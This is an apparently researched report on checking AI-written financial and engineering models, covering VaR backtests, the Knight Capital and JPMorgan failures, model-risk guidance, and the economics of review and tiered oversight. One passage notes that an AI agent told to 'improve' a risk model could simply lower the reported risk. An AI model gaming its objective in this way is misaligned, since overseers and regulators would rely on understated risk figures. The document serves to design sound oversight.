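Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If its one-day 99% VaR is €1 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. A bank can test its VaR model by counting breaches, the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct 99% model should have 2.5 breaches on average.

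The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts the results into zones. Up to four breaches in 250 days is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. Banks outside the green zone generally have to hold more capital against trading losses. The table shows the chance of landing in each zone if breaches on different days are independent.

| Share of days the model really covers | Expected breaches | Green | Yellow | Red |
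|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model meant to cover 99% of days that actually covers 98% should have twice the intended number of breaches, but it still has a 44% chance of a green result. About one in nine correct models lands outside the green zone by chance.

More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a limit of 14 breaches would pass about 92% of correct models and only 10% of those that cover only 98% of days. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and the early data may no longer reflect current markets or what the bank now trades.

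The test is much better at finding large errors. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, a model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% gives a VaR only about 12% too low. A coding mistake that halved the VaR would produce about 31 breaches in a year instead of 2.5, so a bank would probably notice within a few months. A green result is therefore good evidence against a large error but weak evidence that the model is accurate.

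### Trading tests that use tomorrow's information

People who design trading rules test them on past prices. A worthless rule can look excellent in such a test because of look-ahead bias, an easy mistake in which the test uses information nobody had at the time of the trade.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a share rises or falls by 1% each day, so no rule can predict its moves. An AI system tests the rule "hold the share on the day after it rises", but one line of its code uses today's price change instead of yesterday's. The program therefore holds the share only on days when it rises. If it rises on 125 days out of 250, €100 grows to €347. With the line corrected, the average profit is zero.

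The bias can also come from the data. A company's accounts for December may not appear until March, and the company may correct them later, so a test that uses the corrected figures for trades in January relies on information that wasn't available then. A test that uses a list of today's companies also leaves out those that went bankrupt.

An automatic test can find many of these errors. The tester picks a date, deletes any data that wasn't available when trading began that day, and reruns the program. Its decision for that day should stay the same. The faulty program above would fail because it needs a price that doesn't exist yet. But to delete the right data, the tester must know when each figure became public, which may not be the date in the file.

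Language models add a problem that this test can't find. A model trained on text from 2026 may have learned which companies did well in 2020, so its forecasts for 2020 can look good even if it receives only data available at the time. The same can happen when it writes a fixed rule, because it may choose one based on what it learned about that period. A fairer test uses only prices from after the model's training data ends, or runs the rule for a while without real money.

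AI also makes it easy to try many rules. If each worthless rule has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an agent that tries 100 independent ones has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes. The reviewer should ask how many rules the agent tried, and should withhold some data from the agent and use it only once, to test the final rule.

### Which errors to expect from AI

Exam results are a poor guide to how well AI does this work. The accounting error rates that Garousi collected came from old models, and exam questions normally supply every number needed.

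*BC-Bench*, which tests AI on business software, is closer to finance work. Few of the failures in the test stopped the program from building, so a finance team should expect plausible but wrong numbers more often than crashes.

Missing inputs are another likely source of error, as they were in the construction-safety scripts. A request to "price this option" may well omit the volatility, and a model could fill in 20%, a common textbook figure, without mentioning it. The program could require someone to enter a volatility and its source before it runs.

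None of these studies measured how often a current AI system misprices a derivative, so a bank can't take a detection rate or an error rate from them. It can run its own trial by planting the four faults from the option table, and others like them, in working programs. The trial should include the contract that allows early exercise, because a checker that works only from the specification will miss that fault.

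### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two well-documented failures from 2012 show how financial software can go wrong even when AI isn't involved. In the first, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was updating the program that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the function. The 2012 update reused the switch that had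 once turned the old function on.

On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders. It kept sending orders to the market for about 45 minutes, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unintended share purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales.

Reading the new code would not have revealed the problem, because the new code worked correctly on the other seven servers. A program that compared the files on all eight would have found the difference in seconds. A second technician reviewing the deployment could also have found it, and the SEC criticised Knight for not requiring that review.

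People had a chance to stop the failure. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raise an alarm or stop any orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

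Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. No person could have reacted in time, so in this kind of system people have to set the limits beforehand and let a program stop the trading.

The SEC also noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, which is the step of reconciling totals. Since 212 orders should not produce millions of them, even a crude comparison would have stopped the program almost at once.

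### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet

The second failure involved a risk model that people reviewed and approved. In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was trading credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the office responded when its VaR became too high.

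In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Managers raised the limit to $140 million instead of ordering the traders to reduce their positions. The higher limit applied for about a week while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer each replied "I approve" to the request for the increase. Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds by relying on his risk team.

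The new model came into use on 30 January and halved the office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million. According to the bank's investigation, quoted in Rik Green Investor Forum (2013), an investors' blog, a spreadsheet in the model miscalculated the relative change in a rate. It subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their sum, but the model's author had meant to divide by their average.

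Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Dividing the difference, 0.2, by the average, 2.1, gives a relative change of 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by the sum, 4.2, and gives 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so the spreadsheet halves every change and makes the market look less volatile than it is. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) confirms that the mistake lowered the VaR. The mistake may not explain the whole drop, because the bank had also changed the method.

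One hand calculation would have shown that the formula was wrong. Many weaker tests would have missed the error, because the wrong formula still gives zero when nothing changes and a larger number when rates move more. The variance function that returns a fixed fraction of the right answer has the same kind of error.

The bank's review process should also have exposed the problem. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and examined the differences. This time it did only limited testing on past data. Its model reviewers found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but the bank put the model into use before carrying out the plans, and it never did carry them out. The Subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers questioned why the VaR had fallen so far. The model's developer later called the drop surprising and "very significant."

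Pressure from the trading side probably contributed. One trading manager told the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation." The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the pressure sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The office's senior risk officer, hired in 2008, at first reported to the same executive as the top traders. The bank changed the reporting line in 2009 under pressure from regulators, but the officer told investigators that the change had not really made a practical difference.

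The losses, which passed $6.2 billion by the end of 2012, came from the trades, not from the spreadsheet alone. But Dimon testified that the new model had let the traders take more risk. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business-school case study, the bank soon found it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one.

Another of the bank's models gave a much better warning. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from the Subcommittee's chairman to bank regulators, describes a measure of how much the office could lose in a very bad year. At the end of February, before the largest trades, it jumped to $6.3 billion, more than triple its level seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage," and the bank ignored it. The figure was close to the final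 loss partly by luck, because it estimated a worst case rather than a likely result.

People at JPMorgan reviewed the model, approved it, raised the limit and rejected the warning, so one more approval would probably have changed little. The bank needed a reviewer who would recalculate a simple case and could stop the traders from using the model until its developers had fixed it.

### What US supervisors now expect

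On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on bank models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Older articles on bank models usually refer to SR 11-7. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces the same change for the national banks the OCC supervises.

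The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not set enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

Under the guidance, validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its output with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. They normally finish the first validation before anyone uses the model. If the bank can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

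The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An AI system can supply much of the expertise by rebuilding the model from its description, rerunning the tests and listing the assumptions. A separate system with the right instructions may also be fairly independent. But its standing depends on whether a trading manager has to accept its answer. A bank could program its systems to reject any model that has failed validation, but somebody would still decide who may override the block. JPMorgan's reviewers found real problems, so they lacked the power or will to insist on repairs more than the ability to detect errors.

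The guidance doesn't cover simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, which probably includes the lease calculation. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these systems are new and changing quickly. But it defines a model by what it does, regardless of who wrote it. If an AI system writes an option-pricing program, the program is an ordinary quantitative model and the guidance applies to it.

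Despite that exclusion, the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The three regulators plan to ask for views on how banks use AI in this area. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes an OCC report that supports keeping human oversight in banks' AI workflows. In that report, the OCC accepts that banks may start to use generative AI for important financial decisions, and warns that the industry is still working out how to validate it.

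In November 2026, the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for bank examiners. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure increases, with more direct human oversight and more independent validation for the most serious uses. The technology's sophistication matters less, since a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the framework doesn't create new expectations for banks.

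The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. This fits the second and third meanings of human oversight, which are judging the result and taking responsibility for it, but readers can't tell from the statement how thorough the review was.

### The UK's broader rules

The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The table compares the two documents.

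| | US revised guidance | UK SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to calculate their required capital with their own models |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion, since the principles apply regardless of technology |
| Simple calculations | Excluded | Outside the definition of a model, but firms should still control and document them |
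| Validators | Independent enough to stay objective | No part in developing the model and no stake in its approval |
| Follow-up | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Yearly self-assessment, with plans to fix shortcomings |

SS1/23 is more specific about code. It expects firms to verify that a model's code is accurate, controlled and auditable, and that its inputs and reports are correct. Where practicable, developers should compare the model's output with that of a challenger model, an alternative built on the same theory or a different one. This comparison is the repricing step in the sequence above. If managers adjust a model's output by hand because of known weaknesses, they should show the result with and without the adjustment, and someone independent should review the adjustment.

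Since April 2026, banks with their own capital models must also assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The Prudential Regulation Authority held two sessions with 21 firms on how to apply the principles to AI, as described in *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

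In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They also questioned whether a person can stay involved in every step an agent takes. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

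Their argument is strong for an AI agent that makes credit decisions or moves money. It is weaker for an AI-written pricing program, because validators can read the program, test it repeatedly and get the same answer each time. This also makes the program easier to validate than an AI model that is asked for each price.

### Capital, accounts and signatures

Basel's standards become binding only when countries adopt them in their own rules. Under the standards, a bank whose models report less risk can usually hold less capital, so the people who benefit from a low number should not be the ones who check it. The Senate letter recommended that regulators give banks less freedom to design their own risk models, and cited JPMorgan's efforts to lower its capital requirement. An AI agent told to "improve" a risk model could also lower the reported risk, especially if its instructions describe a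 lower VaR as an improvement. The specification should define improvement as better accuracy on data that the agent hasn't seen.

Models also affect a company's published accounts. In July 2012, JPMorgan added $660 million to the trading loss it had reported for the first quarter, after finding that the traders had been overvaluing their positions. Someone outside the trading team had to compare the traders' prices with the market, because adding up those prices correctly would not have revealed the problem.

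Under SS1/23, a bank's audit committee should receive a report at least once a year on how well the bank controls the models behind its accounts, and the external auditors should get it in time to plan their work. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for its control of model risk. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. A company cannot name an AI system as the responsible person under either rule.

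Knight's case shows that a signature alone achieves little. The SEC's rule for brokers required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls met the rule. Knight's 2012 certificate omitted this statement, and the controls were inadequate anyway. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

The person who signs for an AI-written model therefore needs evidence short enough to examine. For the option program, one page could list the clause on when the holder may exercise the option, the source and date of the volatility, and the results from the formula and the tree. It should also include the previous model's results for the same trades. A reader who saw on such a page that the VaR had fallen from $132 million to $66 million while the traders were adding to their positions would have a clear reason not to sign.

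## Deciding how much checking each result gets

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything thoroughly, so a firm has to decide which results get their attention. It can start by comparing what a check is likely to save with what it costs.

### A rule for one more check

Suppose a result is wrong with probability p, a check finds the error with probability d, and an error that gets through costs L. On average the check saves p × d × L. If it costs c, it is worth doing when

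p × d × L > c

This assumes that errors are cheap to fix once someone finds them, and that the check rarely flags correct work.

Take p = 0.13, which is about how often Claude Fable 5.1's single attempts at finite element code failed, and d = 0.8. If an error costs $10,000, the check saves $1,040 on average. Out of 1,000 such programs, about 130 are wrong. The check finds 104 of them and misses 26, so 26 of the 896 programs that pass are still wrong, or 2.9%. The general formula for the remaining error probability is

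p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A second independent check with d = 0.5 finds 13 of those 26 and leaves 13 wrong programs out of 883, or about 1.5%. The check is worth $145 per program if an error costs $10,000, and $145,000 if it costs $10 million. A firm could reasonably skip it for a program that sizes shelves and insist on it for one that sizes bridge girders, even if the same AI wrote both.

The 0.5 must be the share of errors the second check finds among those the first one missed. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors, as two AI reviewers often do, the share might be only 0.2, which would make the second check worth $58 instead of $145.

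All of these inputs are illustrative, and error rates in the field can differ from those on benchmarks. Bhati points out that a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when hidden tests pass, whereas a company starts with incomplete requirements and still has to deploy and maintain the code. The field rate is therefore probably higher. But benchmarks can also overstate the error rate. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve, which found serious problems in the tests or task description for 59.4% of them. The detection rate is just as uncertain. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an AI checker's error rates generally have to be estimated from pilot data with answers that people have verified.

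### Repairs, false alarms and extra hours

Repairs can be expensive, which makes a check worth less. In the cost model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who finds an error in the AI's work has to redo the task. If redoing it costs $2,000, finding a $10,000 error saves only $8,000, and the second check is worth $116 instead of $145.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a check finds 80% of errors but also flags 5% of correct results, and each false alarm costs $200 in staff time to dismiss. If one result in 1,000 is wrong and an error costs $10,000, the check saves an average of $8 per result but wastes almost $10 on false alarms, so the firm would lose money even if the check cost nothing to run.

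*A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) also accounts for the probability that a fault ever causes a failure in use, since a mistake in code that nobody runs costs nothing. Wagner suggests that many kinds of checks find fewer faults with each extra hour, although there was too little data to confirm this.

Suppose an hour of reading finds 40% of the errors still present, the probability p that the result contains an error is 0.13, and an error costs $10,000. The first hour is worth $520. If the reviewer finds nothing, the second hour is worth $329 and the third $204. If review costs $250 an hour, the reviewer should stop after two hours. For static analysis, Wagner suggests that extra effort may not help at all, because a tool that doesn't recognise a pattern won't find it on a second run.

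### Sharing out a fixed number of hours

If a team has 100 hours of review a month and more worthwhile checks than it can do in that time, an hour spent on one check costs the team what that hour would have saved on another, which may be far more than the reviewer's pay. The team should therefore rank checks by expected saving per hour and do them in that order.

The results that look most doubtful aren't always the ones to check first. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI systems that vote on an answer. In one of its settings, each system is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten a shared problem raises every system's error rate to 90%. A 5–4 vote is wrong about 21% of the time and a unanimous vote about 24%, because the shared problem produces many of the unanimous votes. A checker with a 2% error rate should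 therefore start with the unanimous answers. But if the shared problem always misleads the checker too, checking those answers does slightly more harm than good, and the checker should start with the close votes.

A cheap check can show which answers are worth an expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy uses two cut-offs. Suppose a cheap check gives a reliable probability that an answer is right, and an expert who is always right charges $500. Accepting a wrong answer costs $10,000, and throwing away a right one costs $2,000. The firm should accept answers at least 95% likely to be right and discard those at most 25% likely to be right, because in both cases the expected loss is no more than the expert's fee. It should send the rest to the expert. Real experts make mistakes, so the range of answers worth sending is narrower.

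For a task with many steps, the team also has to decide when to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a 16-step image-editing task and finds that the best number of checkpoints falls sharply as the steps become more reliable. If each step is right 70% of the time, the user should check after nearly every step, because all 16 would be right only 0.3% of the time. If each step is right 99% of the time, a few checkpoints are enough, because all 16 would be right 85% of the time.

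### What a clean sample proves

A company that produces thousands of similar results, such as lease valuations, can check a random sample. If it finds no errors in n results, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works because, with an error rate of r, the chance that all n results are correct is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

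Showing that fewer than 0.1% of results are wrong takes about 3,000 checked cases with no errors found. If the check finds one error, the number rises to about 4,700. These figures assume that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 80%, the company needs about 3,750 cases with no errors found, which would take 625 hours at ten minutes each. Sampling on this scale is practical mainly when a trusted program can supply the right answers. For safety-critical software, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of test cases needed for 99% confidence at between 10,000 and 100,000.

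Finding no errors in a sample puts a limit on how common errors are likely to be, but not on how much each one costs. If a firm checks 3,000 trades and finds no errors, up to one trade in 1,000 could still be wrong. That hardly matters if each wrong trade loses $50, but if each could lose $10 million, the average loss could be as high as $10,000 a trade. The firm should therefore check every very large trade and sample the rest.

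Errors also cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a program can fail on a run of similar inputs, or that one failure can corrupt its internal state and cause others. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when conditions suddenly change. If 3,000 test trades come from only 30 kinds of contract and the program is either right or wrong for a whole kind, the sample is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, and the upper limit is about 10%, not 0.1%. Salako and Zhao find that treating such tests as independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes software look much safer than it is.

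A new version of the AI model, new instructions or a new type of customer can also make the old sample misleading, because the errors may be of a different kind. The company can keep the old results, but it should not count them as part of the new sample.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in the cost rule to be on the safe side can backfire. After 30 clean cases, the upper limit is 10%, but a reasonable estimate of the error rate is about 3%. With d = 0.8 and a loss of $10,000, using the upper limit makes a check appear to be worth $800 instead of $250. A team that uses upper limits throughout will send its reviewers to whatever it has sampled least, which may not be where the errors are.

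### A theorem, a structure and a price

The steps of a formally proved theorem need very little human checking. Suppose the chance that a false proof has passed several independent checkers is one in a million, and relying on it would cost $10 million. Even a reading that caught every error would save only $10 on average, which pays for six minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

The theorem's statement deserves much more attention, because mistakes in formal statements are common even after expert review. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10%, a reader would find 80% of mistakes, and $50,000 of work depends on the theorem. Reading the statement is then worth $4,000, far more than the cost of the few minutes it takes if the definitions are already in Mathlib. But reading the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take 56 hours, which would cost $5,600 even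 at $100 an hour. The reader could instead check the definitions their work uses most and have an AI search the rest for mistakes.

In a structural simulation, the possible loss is often so large that almost any check that can find a new error is worth doing. The failure of the Sleipner A platform cost about $700 million. If one such design in 1,000 contains an error that would cause a loss that large, and a one-hour hand estimate would find 80% of these errors, the estimate saves $560,000 on average. At the same rates, it saves 40 cents for a bracket that costs $500 to replace. Where a failure could kill people, money doesn't measure the whole loss, and the law may require checks that the cost rule would not.

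For a pricing model, the loss depends on how many times the firm uses the wrong price. In the earlier example, entering the wrong volatility overpriced the call option by €1.89, which comes to €189,000 on 100,000 options. If the chance of such an error is 5% and checking the source of the volatility would reveal 80% of such errors, the check saves an average of €7,560 and takes a few minutes.

The loss also grows until someone notices the error. If a daily comparison with market prices reveals the error after one day instead of 20, and the firm trades about the same amount each day, the loss falls to a twentieth. Monitoring, trading limits and an easy way to undo a change all reduce L, and they can cost less than another attempt to reduce p. Bank supervisors may expect a full validation even when the calculation suggests that a lighter check would do.

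| Result | What a machine can do | What needs a person | What drives the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally proved theorem | Check every step, list the axioms and search for counterexamples to the statement | Decide whether the statement and its definitions match the intended theorem | The number of new definitions |
| Structural simulation | Test the code on known solutions, refine the mesh and calculate the uncertainty | Confirm the loads, supports and materials, and judge whether any physical test resembles the real use | Expert time for each new design, and physical tests |
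| Pricing model | Compare prices with a formula and a second model, reconcile totals and count breaches | Settle what the contract means, choose inputs that have no market price and decide who may override a failed check | The number of contract types, and how often markets or products change |

An AI system can also help with the work in the third column, for example by listing every clause in a contract that affects its price. A person still has to decide whether the list is good enough to act on.

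### Oversight in tiers

Estimating p, d and L for every change takes time, so some organisations sort changes into a few groups. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* proposes three tiers for regulated firms. It draws on a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human involvement when AI contributes to decisions such as credit approval.

Tier 1 covers code for such decisions, like a new credit threshold. A person approves the approach before the AI writes anything and approves the finished code before the firm uses it. Tier 2 covers most code that affects customers, like a date filter in a banking app. The AI writes and tests this code on its own, but a person approves its release. Tier 3 covers code for internal tools, like an extra field in a log. This code goes into use automatically, and the firm monitors it.

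These tiers are sensible because they roughly follow the size of the loss an error could cause. The sorting also depends on whether the firm can reverse the change and whether personal data are involved, but not on how likely the code is to be wrong or whether a reviewer would notice. For example, a one-line change to a credit threshold gets two human approvals, while a complicated internal program that supplies the data for a risk report might get none.

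The order of the steps is also a problem. The procedure is supposed to send a change to Tier 1 whenever the classification is uncertain. But it sends all customer-facing code to Tier 2 before checking for uncertainty, unless it has already classified the code as Tier 1. If the procedure fails to identify a customer-facing form as part of account approval, the form goes to Tier 2 however doubtful the classification is.

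The procedure also tests for links to Tier 1 functions too late, after the customer test. As a result, a program that feeds directly into credit approval goes to Tier 1 if it is internal but to Tier 2 if customers use it. This contradicts the paper's claim that higher risk never leads to less oversight. Moving both tests ahead of the customer test would fix the problem.

The paper estimates, from assumed figures rather than a trial, that its system would preserve 84–97% of the speed of AI coding done without such controls. The middle estimate of 91% assumes that 70% of the work is in Tier 3 and 10% in Tier 1. For a lender with 40% of its work in Tier 1 and 30% in each of the other two tiers, the same assumptions about speed give 77%.

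The paper's requirements for moving work to a lower tier include at least 20 clean releases in a row, a rejection rate below 5%, and approval from the firm's compliance staff. By the sampling argument, however, 20 clean releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so a firm should ask for a much longer record before it stops reviewing code that could cause large losses.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 code changes at Meta and put 331,720 of them into use. To skip human review, a change has to pass fixed rules, a statistical estimate of its risk, a review by a language model and automatic tests. A person reviews any change that fails, and all code subject to the Sarbanes–Oxley rules on financial reporting.

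Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. This shows that RADAR can pick out a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, which is what a tiered system needs. It doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because RADAR handles changes that already look safe. Meta relaxed the risk limit for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and reports no loss of safety.

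RADAR has safeguards that other firms could copy. Each automated source of changes, such as a standard set of instructions for removing unused code, needs a clean record over the previous 60 days and has a daily limit. Approved changes from these sources wait a set time before going into use, so a person can still reject them.

### Predicting how much work a review will take

A team could plan its reviewers' time better if it knew in advance which changes would need the most review. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict this for 33,707 pull requests by AI agents. They counted a request as high-effort if it was in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. Their model used information available at the start, such as the number of changed lines and the file types.

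The model ranked a high-effort request above an ordinary one about 96% of the time, and the fifth of requests it ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort ones. Ranking by the number of changed lines alone was correct 93% of the time, so a team could get most of the benefit by sorting requests by length. But on projects the model had not seen before, its rankings were correct about 83% of the time, and rankings by length alone were correct 65% of the time.

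*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with requests from both people and agents. Its models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in the time until acceptance. Predicting exact amounts, as these models did, is harder than picking out the top fifth, and the time also depends on when reviewers are free. The best model for predicting acceptance scored 0.958 on a common measure of accuracy, but always guessing "accepted" scored 0.957, because projects accepted about 92% of the requests.

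Even a perfect prediction of review effort would give only c, the cost of the check, not whether the code is wrong or what an error would cost. Renaming a variable in 300 files may lead to a long review with little at stake, while a one-character mistake in a discount formula may draw no comments and lose millions. Dao and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting complex requests that come without a plan. That could save reviewers time, but a team shouldn't skip a review because the predicted effort is low.

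Predictions of harm are more useful for deciding how much checking each result gets. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for finding risky code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, which had been blocking all changes during live events. The model found 83% of the risky changes. The complexity of the code's structure predicted risk much better than the number of added or deleted lines, which was unreliable.

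In an example Adams and colleagues give of how Meta's risk score can work, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. If the other inputs are the same, an hour spent reviewing changes in that group is worth 13.5 times as much as an hour spent on the rest.

### When the inputs are guesses

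The cost rule depends on p and L, and Wagner admits that the inputs to such models are hard to measure. But a firm often needs to know only whether p is above the break-even point, c / (d × L). If a check costs $500, finds half the errors and protects against a loss of $10 million, it is worth doing when more than one result in 10,000 is wrong. Almost any AI-written program is more likely than that to be wrong. If the loss is $10,000, the break-even point is 10%, and the firm needs a better estimate of p.

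The same calculation works with ranges. Suppose p is between 1% and 10%, and L is between $5,000 and $50,000. A check that finds half the errors is then worth between $25 and $2,500. The firm should do the check if it costs $10 and skip it if it costs $5,000. It needs more data only if the cost is between $25 and $2,500, which a small pilot could supply.

A more serious weakness is that the rule uses averages. It treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company might survive only the $10,000 loss. Such a company should set L well above the direct loss. Whoever sets L should also not gain from a quick approval, just as traders should not validate their own risk models.

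### Tired reviewers and extra output

The detection rate d falls when reviewers are tired or hurried. Suppose a reviewer finds half the errors when reading 10 changes a day, but only a fifth when reading 20. If 10% of the changes contain an error, the reviewer finds an average of 0.5 errors a day at the slower pace and 0.4 at the faster one, despite reading twice as many changes. Measuring d with planted errors at the normal daily workload would capture this effect, but a short trial with rested reviewers would not.

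Good automatic checks can make human reviewers less attentive. If only 1.5% of the results that reach a person are wrong, the person sees about 67 results for every error and may stop expecting to find any. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something. A reviewer who approves everything in 30 seconds is probably not checking, although the work may be very good. Planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them can help show which explanation is right.

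Firms may also use the time AI saves to produce more instead of checking more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With the full range of AI coding tools, including agents that work alone, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and finished releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages, such as review, limits output, and that extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for it. Their data can't show how much of the delay is due to review, or whether software quality changed.

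At Meta, each developer submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier and the average change was about twice as long, so the lines to review per developer may have roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Suppose a team produces 100 results a month, and 2.9% are still wrong after the automatic checks. Reviewers check all 100 and find half of those errors, so about 1.5 errors a month get through. If output triples and the reviewers can still check only 100 results, about 7 errors get through, five times as many as before.

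A firm can prevent this by planning its checking capacity before it increases output. Bhati proposes tracking the "verification tax", which is the cost of tests, review, security checks and repairs divided by the cost of generating the code. If the code costs $5 to generate and $145 to check and repair, the ratio is 29. A high ratio may be justified if the code controls something dangerous, and a low one may mean that people are skipping checks. A manager who is about to triple the firm's use of AI can use the ratio to plan for the extra checking and repair.

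Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human checking capacity to limit how much of AI's output the economy can safely use. They argue that firms will then find it profitable to use unchecked work, because others bear part of the loss. The second check in the earlier example was worth $145. If customers bear 90% of a $10,000 loss, that check is worth only $14.50 to the firm, which will skip it if it costs $50. Making firms liable for the full loss would restore their incentive to check.

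Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior work removes the training that produces expert checkers. Their argument is theoretical, and it may overstate how strictly human time limits checking. Proof assistants have cut the human effort needed to check some results from years to minutes. The limit is more realistic for results without a machine-checkable proof, including most simulations and forecasts.

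The same conflict of interest can arise inside a project. Someone can produce a long change with AI in minutes and leave a colleague to spend hours reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners, points out that reviewers may no longer be able to tell from the code how much effort or understanding went into it. It recommends that projects make the evidence, the person responsible and the work required of reviewers visible before review begins. A team could require the author to submit the test results, the source of each important input and an estimate of the loss if the change is wrong. The reviewer would then have most of the information needed to apply the cost rule before opening the code.
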